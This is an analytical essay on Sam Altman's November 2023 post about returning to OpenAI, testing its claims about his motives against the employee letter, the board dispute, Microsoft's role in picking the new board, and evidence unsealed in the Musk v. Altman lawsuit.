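# Sam Altman's November 2023 post on his return to OpenAI: what it said and whether the record bears it out

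## What Altman wrote, and the five days before it

Late on November 21, 2023, Sam Altman announced on X (formerly Twitter) that he was returning to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, four days after its board fired him as chief executive. His announcement (the return post) was three lower-case sentences totaling 69 words, in which he described his own conduct since the firing. A reader can take his account as an honest description of a rescue or as a flattering description of a fight for control. The two readings differ most over his plan to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which he had announced that Sunday and dropped by Tuesday night.

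The best copy of the text is on Microsoft's blog, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), which places Altman's words above Nadella's. Altman began by writing that he loved OpenAI and that everything he had done over the past few days was "in service of keeping this team and its mission together". OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Altman's claim about his motive is sweeping, because "everything" rules out his having done anything for another reason.

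"When i decided to join msft on sun evening", Altman wrote next, using Microsoft's stock ticker, it was clear that this was "the best path for me and the team". He was describing how things looked on Sunday evening, so he did not contradict himself by returning to OpenAI on Tuesday. He wrote only that he had decided to join Microsoft, not that he had started work there or signed anything.

Altman's last sentence opens "with the new board and w satya's support" and says he looked forward to returning and to building on OpenAI's "strong partnership" with Microsoft. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the new board, and the other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. The sentence gives the new directors and the support of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as Altman's reasons for being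 willing to return, though it does not strictly thank Nadella. Space Daily's *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO after shock ouster* fairly paraphrased him as saying that his return had Nadella's backing.

Altman did not mention the directors who had fired him, their reasons, or an independent investigation. *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (Axios, 2023) cites a source who said the investigation was part of the deal. Little can be read into these omissions, because the post was only 69 words long and he wrote it minutes after an agreement. He was willing to discuss the directors and a review publicly eight days later, when he and Taylor published a longer staff message. In it, he thanked Nadella and three of the directors who had fired him, wrote that he bore the fourth no ill will, and said the new board would oversee a review of recent events.

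People date the post to both November 21 and November 22, and both are right, depending on the time zone. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) puts OpenAI's own announcement "just after 10pm" on November 21, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* (2023), a republished NPR report, has Altman posting minutes later. Microsoft's blog, which already included his text, is timestamped 10:15 p.m., so he posted within about a quarter of an hour after 10 p.m. in California, when it was past 1 a.m. in New York. The copy embedded by IT Business (2023) is therefore dated November 22, and the site's own text above it says Altman had posted "late last night".

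### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 its leaders put a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. The new company could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $12 billion in later rounds, according to GeekWire, hence the usual figure of about $13 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it constrained anybody much.

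Despite its investment, Microsoft had no seat on the board. It did have the right to approve what an internal OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions". GeekWire's examples are changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They do not include dismissing the chief executive, and the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the directors' choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

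The directors could act this way because they sat on the board of the nonprofit, which OpenAI (2023) described on the day of the firing as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most of them were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. The board's duty was to the mission. Unlike an ordinary company board, it did not have to answer to shareholders for firing a successful chief executive against the wishes of the company's biggest investor.

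Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, also sat on the board. The other members were the four directors who fired Altman (the old board): Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay on. They said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work. They said little else at the time. Axios reported on the night of the return that the board had since clarified that no "malfeasance" was involved, but its own timeline attributes those words to a staff memo by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI's CEO* also attributes them to the chief operating officer, and adds that he wrote that the decision had surprised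 him. The assurance therefore came from one of Altman's executives, which makes it weaker evidence of the directors' reasons than a statement of their own would be.

### November 17 to 21

The order of events is mostly undisputed. Reporters, including Duffy and Madhok in *OpenAI's wild week. How the Sam Altman story unfolded*, built timelines of the crisis as it happened, and court papers later supplied some exact times.

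- Friday, November 17: At about noon in California the old board fired Altman on a video call and published its statement. It also took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned within hours.
- Saturday, November 18: Altman's side and the directors began negotiating. That night a senior executive told staff in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back, as Fortune (2023) relayed from The Information.
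- Sunday, November 19: Altman went to OpenAI's offices on a guest badge to negotiate. The talks failed, the old board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as the next interim chief, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.
- Monday, November 20: Shear (2023) promised an independent investigator and wrote that the removal had gone "very badly" in process and communications. Nearly all the staff signed a letter (the employee letter) threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the old board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.
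- Tuesday, November 21: The two sides settled on the new board, and shortly after 10 p.m. OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle".

Altman's choice of "returning", as something he looked forward to, fits that last phrase. OpenAI did not formally reinstate him until November 29.

He had also been using the words "team" and "mission" for three days before he wrote of keeping "this team and its mission together". On Saturday night he posted that he loved "the OpenAI team so much". According to Axios, he posted "the mission continues" on November 19, and on Monday he ended a post with "one team, one mission". The repetition could mean that he was saying what he cared about or that he had settled on a message early, and the wording alone can't show which.

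### What newsrooms did with the post

Most of the coverage quoted the post without comment. The NPR report ended its account of the news with the post's first sentence, as did Semafor's *Sam Altman is returning to OpenAI* (2023). Axios ran the first two sentences in a round-up of reactions, between OpenAI's statement and Nadella's. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* printed all three without comment, though its recap of the week described the Microsoft deal as announced "but apparently not final".

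TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Returns to Company 4 Days After Being Fired* is a partial exception. It told readers that it was quoting the post exactly as written, then noted that Altman had accepted a job at Microsoft and had not made clear whether that had changed. The point is small and perhaps overcautious, since he had just said he was going back to OpenAI, but it responded to what he had written about Microsoft, which hardly anyone else did.

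Editors also cut the post in different places, which gave their readers rather different impressions of Altman. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023), written for Fortune's business audience, quoted only the third sentence. It presented a chief executive with a new board and a strong commercial partner, and left out his love for OpenAI and its mission. NPR included the love and the mission but left out Microsoft. Neither cut is dishonest, but both omit the second sentence, which the later argument depends on.

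Some news stories also made small changes to Altman's wording. Popular Science added "[sic]" to his lower-case "i've" and, a few words later, printed "in service of keep this team". BBC's *Sam Altman* supplied capital letters and changed "i'm looking forward" to "I am looking forward". Data Center Dynamics' *Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI with new board* put some of its expansions in square brackets but changed "msft" to "Microsoft" without them. These changes don't alter what Altman claimed, but the Microsoft copy and TheWrap's are safer to quote from than whichever news story comes up first.

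Little has been written about the wording of the post, but much has been written about the crisis, some of it sceptical from the first night. Gordon called the affair a "power struggle", and so did The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023). Axios thought the outcome looked at first glance like "a total victory for Altman", though the departing directors had kept one seat through D'Angelo. Duffy and Madhok named Altman and Microsoft as the apparent winners. But these writers did not compare their own description with Altman's and ask whether both could be true. They had little evidence to go on that night, because almost everything that could test a claim about his motives was still in private text threads.

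### Where the later evidence comes from

Much of what the public now knows about those threads comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and the company had broken a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. Brockman and Microsoft were also defendants. In January 2026, as the case (Musk v. Altman) headed for trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. According to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, they included parts of depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) by Altman, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. These witnesses include most of the people who made the decisions in November 2023.

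GeekWire's reporters, who went through more than 200 of the documents, described the exhibits as "a partial record selected to support" Musk's claims. Messages that make Altman look calculating were therefore more likely to be included than messages that make him look selfless. Some of the released material was also incomplete. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported that the first release of a text thread about candidates for the new board had the names blacked out, and that many became public only when lawyers introduced a fuller version during Nadella's trial testimony.

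The depositions warrant further caution because the witnesses gave them in 2025, about two years after the events, and several had a lot to gain or lose from how the story was told. Heath notes that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the firing. Altman and Nadella wrote their texts to each other during the crisis, before Musk sued, so the texts deserve more weight where they conflict with later testimony.

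The verdict supports neither reading because it included no finding on credibility. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Before trial she had said that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", which seemed to suggest there would be some ruling on this, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed* reported that the trial ended "without reaching the merits".

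Musk vowed to appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" behind the jury's finding, but that finding concerned Musk's deadline to sue. Even a full verdict on his claims would have been about promises made to an early donor, so the jurors never had to decide why Altman acted as he did in the five days after his firing.

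## The case that Altman was holding the company together

The jurors heard Altman's explanation, though they never had to rule on it. On May 12, 2026, answering questions from William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, he testified that he spent the hours after the firing in a "fog of war". According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge, he then said that people began quitting OpenAI, that he went to Brockman's house to look for a way to stabilize the company, and that he had calls with directors about coming back. He said he was "still very angry" and expected to have to "clean up a mess I didn't make", but was willing to return under different conditions.

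He also told the jury that he had been tempted to do pure research at Microsoft. He said he could have made "a ton of money" there and had "a much easier life", but he went back because he "cared about the mission and the people". According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, he thought there would be no later chance to create a lab with OpenAI's mission and structure. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that at first he did not want to return at all, and that he attributed his change of mind to love of the mission and of what the company had built.

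"The mission and the people" is close to "this team and its mission", which he had posted two and a half years earlier. In court he also spoke of anger, reluctance and the pull of a quieter job, which he had left out of the post. The post was about what he had done, so these feelings don't make it false. They do make "everything" harder to accept, because a man who at first did not want to go back was presumably thinking about himself for some of that weekend. In the post he described joining Microsoft as the best path for him and the team, but in court he called it the comfortable option he gave up for the team's sake.

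Altman said all this as a defendant. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from the board and to send more than $130 billion back to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Admitting that he had returned for power or money would have helped Musk, so Altman's statement that he returned for the mission is weak evidence by itself. His anger is a better sign of candor than that statement or his admission about Microsoft, which also helped him because a tempting alternative makes the return look like a sacrifice.

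Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy and then listed former colleagues who had called him a liar. He also pressed Altman on his terms for returning, which were that the old board leave and be replaced by a "stable" one that "would work with me". Altman replied that he had needed such reassurances, and that the directors who fired him had also rehired him and appointed their successors. "I was willing to run back into a burning building", he said, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

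An earlier version of the story deserves more weight because Altman told it in January 2024, before Musk sued. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that after the firing he "immediately" began thinking about what to do next, and that he did not seriously consider returning until some of the directors called him the following morning. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, also quotes him as saying that the board "did have all of the power there". So he did not invent the reluctance for the jury. If he was right about the calls, the people who had just removed him were the first to suggest that he return.

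His other accounts add less. An undated Particle News summary reports that he called the aftermath of his return a "complete mess", with government investigations and leaks from former directors. That fits his complaint about cleaning up but doesn't explain why he came back. His message to staff when OpenAI formally reinstated him is more revealing. He thanked Taylor, Summers, Brian Chesky (the chief executive of Airbnb) and Will Hurd (a politician and former OpenAI director) for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission". Taylor and Summers had just joined the new board, and staff had proposed Hurd for it. Altman seems not to have distinguished much between serving the mission and getting OpenAI running again under his leadership.

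### Witnesses who feared a collapse

The case for Altman is stronger when it rests on other people, particularly those with little reason to flatter him. Murati had complained about his management before the firing, and she left in 2024 to found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. Yet she testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (The Verge, 2026). On the Monday of the crisis, she asked Nadella for a public statement to bring the team together, writing that it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started the AI company xAI. The message is better evidence than her testimony because she wrote it to solve an immediate problem, not to persuade a jury.

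Murati returned to the subject at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, summarized her as saying that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not come back. But in the words it quotes, she said that she had realized the directors' decision could be catastrophic and felt she had to act fast, and that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not done so.

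The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* covers the same interview, in which Murati again credits her own involvement with preventing an implosion. She said that protecting the mission and the team had guided her throughout, which is nearly what Altman claimed about himself. When the interviewer asked whether she still trusted him, she avoided the question. Her account is good evidence that the company was in danger, but she did not vouch for Altman's motives, and she had her own change of sides to explain.

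Nadella testified that he worried employees would leave en masse after Brockman decided to go with Altman. He wanted to hire both men, partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band", he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI. Microsoft was a defendant and had $13 billion invested, so his worry was commercial as well as sincere. He also said Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded.

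Sutskever's testimony is the most useful of the three, because he had voted to fire Altman and did not take back his reasons. He told the court that he had long doubted Altman's truthfulness, but he backed Altman's return after Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff and most of them threatened to quit. He felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

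Sutskever's $4 billion in vested shares gave him a large financial stake in OpenAI's survival, and WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put that stake at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. But he already owned those shares when he voted for the firing, so they can't fully explain what he did that week. The difference between Friday and Monday was that OpenAI now stood to lose its staff.

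Emmett Shear, whom the old board had picked to replace Altman, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the settlement that ended his own job, and called it the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders", as Gordon reported. Shear had little to gain from saying so. He had also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, which suggests that they had not persuaded even him. But he had been in the job for only three days when he made that judgment about safety, and he was comparing Altman's return with the alternatives that remained by Tuesday, when most of the staff were threatening to leave.

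None of these people said that OpenAI had already failed, and Altman boasted in his staff message that it "did not lose a single customer". The danger was that its researchers and engineers would leave, and the best evidence for that is the letter in which they threatened to.

### The employee letter

In their letter of November 20, OpenAI employees demanded that the old board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that all the current directors then resign. They also demanded that Altman and Brockman be reinstated. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman were to run, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. "May choose" leaves some room for retreat, but a later sentence is firmer: "We will take this step imminently" (text from Neowin's *Over half of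 OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*).

Counts of the signatures vary because people kept signing. Gordon gave 700, iFeng more than 700 and Field more than 750. The best dated figure comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. That is 97 percent, which matches the "97%/98%" Altman later gave at Davos. Murati signed first. Sutskever's signature was more surprising because he was demanding his own resignation as a director.

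The staff appealed to the mission as well as their jobs. They wrote that the way the directors removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They also complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

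The signatories evidently thought that last remark discredited the directors. Yet a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity could defend it, at least in principle, because a company can get in the way of the purpose it was set up to serve. Altman's phrase "this team and its mission" implies instead that the mission belongs to the team and would suffer if the team broke up. Anyone who finds the return post fair must partly share that view.

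Altman's defenders have a decent argument that keeping the team together was the only way left to keep its work under the nonprofit's mission. By Monday, if he did not return, most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft, an ordinary company that answers to shareholders, and others would have gone to competitors. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV, according to Fortune (2023). In either case the same people would have gone on building similar systems, and the nonprofit would have had no say over them.

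### Loyalty to Altman, and the share sale

The obvious objection is that Altman himself was a large part of the danger. Staff were threatening to leave because he had gone, and he had a job waiting at the company that was offering to hire them. If he had accepted the dismissal and urged everyone to stay, fewer might have signed. Helen Toner similarly thought Murati could have given the firing legitimacy by supporting it. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said Murati had held back to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Toner was right, the near collapse depended on what a few influential people did after the firing.

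Altman's defenders argue first that the board created the crisis. Altman testified that he had told the directors it was "a terrible way to execute" the decision and that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. They answered that it was too late to stop. They would not explain their charge even to him, and staff had their own grievances, including the replacement of Murati as interim chief within two days. At trial, Sutskever criticized his fellow directors for rushing, inexperience and relying on poor legal advice. During the talks, Altman texted Murati that he would walk away if it helped.

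This answers the charge that he caused the crisis, but it does not show that only his return could have ended it. Nobody knows how many people would have stayed if he had asked them to work for Shear. The witnesses who thought OpenAI needed him were judging a situation that his plan to join Microsoft had already changed.

The staff who signed the letter also had a financial reason to want the company restored quickly, whatever they thought of Altman or the mission. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion, and they would have lost that opportunity if the company had collapsed.

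Altman's answer, given at Davos, was that resigning "would have torched everyone's equity", and for many employees that equity was most of their wealth. He found their willingness to sign "quite unusual". He was right that leaving would have been expensive, even though Microsoft had offered to match their pay. But threatening to leave cost much less than leaving, and it was also the most likely way to save the shares. Employees therefore had good reason to sign whether they cared only about the share sale or only about the mission.

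Altman, by contrast, testified that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, so he had no shares of his own to protect in the sale. Molo pointed out that Altman had held an indirect interest through another company, which he had not disclosed when he told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity. Even so, a wish to make money is a poor explanation for his return, especially if he could have earned a fortune at Microsoft. A wish to run OpenAI is a better explanation, and his lack of shares is not evidence against it.

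The letter is strong evidence that the risk to the team was real, whether the staff would have left out of principle, loyalty or self-interest. It is much weaker evidence about why Altman acted. The signatories wrote about the directors' conduct and did not claim to know his reasons. The letter was also not independent of him. The Edge Singapore reported that the directors' resignation had been a sticking point in their talks with his side on Sunday, and the staff demanded the same thing the next day. Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it, and he texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

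## The case that Altman was fighting to regain control

The directors seemed not to care if everyone quit because they considered their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission", as they told staff in a November 19 memo. Two days later, Altman wrote that he had spent the past few days serving the mission. His post doesn't mention that the two sides had been fighting over what the mission required, and the strongest case against the post starts from that omission.

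On the afternoon of the firing, about 15 executives questioned the directors on a call. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes the exchange and draws on interviews with more than 25 people. Toner was replying to a claim about legal duty, but her answer was a terrible thing to say to people who worked there, and staff held it against the directors in their letter.

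She stood by it. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 she told The Wall Street Journal that the mission came first. She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to make her resign by arguing that she would breach her duties if the company collapsed.

### What the directors said he had done

Toner said in the same interview that the firing was about trust, not AI safety. She gave a fuller list of allegations the following May, which Meyer (2024) covered in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*. Toner said Altman had hidden from the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

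Toner also complained that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing, according to GeekWire. Altman answered that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that this was a "research preview" of existing technology, though he admitted he probably had not emailed them about it. That is a fair defense of one launch, but Toner replied that she was "used to the board not being very informed", which suggests she was less bothered by the launch than by how regularly the board was left uninformed.

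A more serious allegation concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing in late 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) relays a similar account from The New Yorker. Toner is the person who checked in both accounts, so they may rest only on her word and whatever documents she obtained.

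The last straw for some directors was Altman's response to a paper Toner published in October 2023, which praised Anthropic, a rival lab, for delaying a product. Altman told her it could cause problems. The Times reported that he then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

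Sutskever had meanwhile sent his fellow directors secret memos. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, which summarizes The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, describes a document of about seventy pages alleging a "consistent pattern" of lying. In one example, Altman played down the need for safety approvals to Murati, citing OpenAI's general counsel. When she asked the lawyer, he said he was "confused where sam got that impression".

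IBTimes UK notes that Altman disputes several of the events in that investigation and says he does not recall others. Murati told the magazine that she stood by what she had told the board. Yet she had signed the employee letter, so it was evidently possible to want Altman back and still believe much of what the directors said about him.

If the allegations were true, it is easy to see why the directors claimed to be defending the mission. They were unpaid, part-time, and dependent on the chief executive for most of what they knew. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), senior executives who had problems with Altman approached the directors warily because they feared repercussions if he found out. A board in that position can't supervise its chief executive, and bringing Altman back while removing the people who had objected to him would leave the nonprofit in charge on paper only. Semafor's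 *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes some directors' view that his role "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted".

Hardly anyone outside the board could judge this argument in November 2023, because the directors did not make it. Their outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said in public. They told the executives that Altman had lied to the board and that they could not elaborate. There was also no single decisive document to release. Andrew Marantz, who wrote the New Yorker investigation with Ronan Farrow, said that if Sutskever's memos had contained a simple smoking gun, it would have become public long before.

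### The campaign for his return

On the video call, Altman asked the directors, "How can I help?" and assured them that he would support an interim chief executive. But within hours he had "declared war on OpenAI's board", according to the Times report.

In between, Altman considered leaving for good. He later told Bloomberg Businessweek that his initial reaction was to start another AI company, which he planned to pitch to investors with Brockman, according to Fortune (2025). A new company would have drawn people away from OpenAI and its nonprofit, so for at least a few hours he was considering the opposite of keeping the team and its mission together. He did not go through with it, and the post was about what he had done. Still, his friend Chesky, who helped talk him out of it along with the veteran Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway, urged him to "fight back at least a little more".

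Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday, two directors, D'Angelo and McCauley, phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilize the company, which confirms his statement at Davos that they called him. That day more than two dozen supporters came to his house in San Francisco, set up laptops in the kitchen and living room, and lobbied for his reinstatement. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief. By Sunday Altman and his allies had told the directors to resign by 10 a.m. or everyone would leave.

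Farrow and Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people for their investigation, put more weight on investors. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow described Altman as "clawing his way back", partly by telling a group of investors that the board had fired him over something "vaporous". Gizmodo calls the effort a "five-day media blitz". A tech executive quoted in the magazine compared watching Altman outmaneuver his colleagues to seeing "an A.G.I. breaking out of the box". IBTimes UK interpreted the remark as half impressed and half alarmed.

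The Sunday deadline is the hardest fact here to fit with the return post. Altman wrote that everything he did served to keep the team together, yet his side was threatening mass resignations that same weekend. In TIME's *CEO of the Year* (2023), a person familiar with the discussions said staff and directors were playing "a gigantic game of chicken". Such a threat works only if the other side believes it will be carried out.

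Altman's defenders can reply that he made the threat so that he wouldn't have to carry it out, and that others made it too. On Friday night, while he was still deciding what to do, executives told the directors that they would all leave unless the board resigned. Fortune reported on Sunday that Murati and several other senior executives were pushing for the board to resign. The directors were bargaining too, and had begun looking for another interim chief in case the talks failed. But Altman was still campaigning to regain control, even though he had a lot of help and many of the people helping him thought they were saving their company.

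### Choosing the new board with Microsoft

On Tuesday, November 21, hours before he posted, Altman was texting with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about who would sit on OpenAI's next board. Nadella later added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to the thread. The thread is the best evidence for the critical reading because its participants were trying to get something done and didn't expect the public to see it.

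When Altman asked whether one candidate "would be ok with you", Nadella replied "No". Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, GeekWire reported once the names became public. Altman's camp had suggested Greene to the directors two days before Scott objected. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had objected to her and to the games executive Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott called Belinda Johnson, a former Airbnb executive, "great". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

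GeekWire described this as "something closer to a shadow veto" over the people who would oversee the nonprofit's mission. Musk's lawyers made a similar argument, and one asked Nadella why he hadn't proposed anyone who had worked on safety. Nadella answered that he saw a different problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. That was a reasonable concern for an investor, but the directors' duty was to the mission, and Microsoft, which sells AI products, was helping to decide who was mature enough to carry out that duty.

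Nadella argued that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. He was formally right, but his answer is a better defense of Microsoft than of Altman, because it implies that Altman invited the largest investor to vet the nonprofit's directors. The old board also could not easily ignore Microsoft on Tuesday, when most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to go and work there.

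Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his firing. Smith objected, calling Summers "so mercurial" and warning Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". Altman replied that he would accept it, then added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". In the same message he asked, "can you guys live with it?"

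A defender would see this as close to proof. Altman was giving up his board seat, submitting to an investigation, and giving power over his job to a man his ally considered too risky. If he had cared only about control, he would have had reason to hold out for better terms. He also said privately what he would say publicly that night, to people who would have understood if he had written that he wanted his job back.

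"This" could have meant OpenAI, the partnership with Microsoft, or the deal that made Altman chief executive again, and the proposal would have saved all three. He next asked whether Microsoft, which had no vote, could live with the arrangement. Elsewhere in the thread he thanked the three executives for their "partnership and trust" and said he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on", where "you" meant Microsoft.

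The line is good evidence that Altman thought something needed saving and that he would make a sacrifice to save it. It doesn't distinguish OpenAI's survival from his own return, and he may not have either.

The thread also counts against the cruder versions of the critics' story. According to the Times report, the old board had encouraged Taylor's addition and D'Angelo had suggested Summers, though Gizmodo calls both new members "Altman allies". Summers joined despite Smith's objection, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat. Microsoft's influence shows more clearly in who was left off the board than in who joined it. Altman had helped select the new board but did not obviously control it.

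### The investigation he accepted

Altman had at first resisted an investigation. On Sunday the two sides were still arguing over whether a law firm should review his leadership and whether he should rejoin the board. The Times report says the addition of Summers persuaded him to accept the review and stay off the board.

The law firm WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing him. It also found that the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board that month, less than four months after giving up his seat to get the deal.

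Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, so Fortune (2024) went too far in reading the findings to mean that the directors should not have fired Altman. The finding about safety contradicted the directors less than it seemed to, since Toner had already said that the issue was trust. The same article noted that the published summary did not explain what had caused the breakdown in trust.

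OpenAI published that summary but no full report. Toner and McCauley complained in May 2024 that the company had given few specifics and had not made the report available to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers replied that the reviewers had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, and that both women had contributed. They added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their reply shows that the reviewers worked hard, but it does not let anyone else check the conclusion. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back.

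Altman conceded in 2024 that the board's power to fire him had not worked in practice, which is close to what his critics say. The old board had the legal authority to fire him and used it, but agreed to his return within five days. His concession does not show that he set out to defeat the nonprofit's control of the company. But he benefited when that control failed, and in his return post he welcomed the outcome without mentioning the failure.

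### What critics drew from the outcome

Within days, a few observers spoke bluntly about that harm. In *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023), Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University, argued that the directors had chosen correctly and their defeat showed that in a battle between AI profits and ethics "it's no contest". Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, warned Fortune of a brain drain as employees decided which side they were on. He also said that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation for anyone who valued having it in one place, which is the half of Altman's case that concerns keeping the team together.

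Fortune's *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023) reported that Musk wondered aloud what had frightened Sutskever, but Musk owned a competitor and had his own quarrel with Altman. Paul Graham's view is more interesting because he was Altman's friend. He co-founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, which Altman had once run, and mentored him there. When asked why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer, Graham told the Times that many people do so once they have enough money, and also that "he likes power". However, Graham was describing Altman's temperament, not what he did that November.

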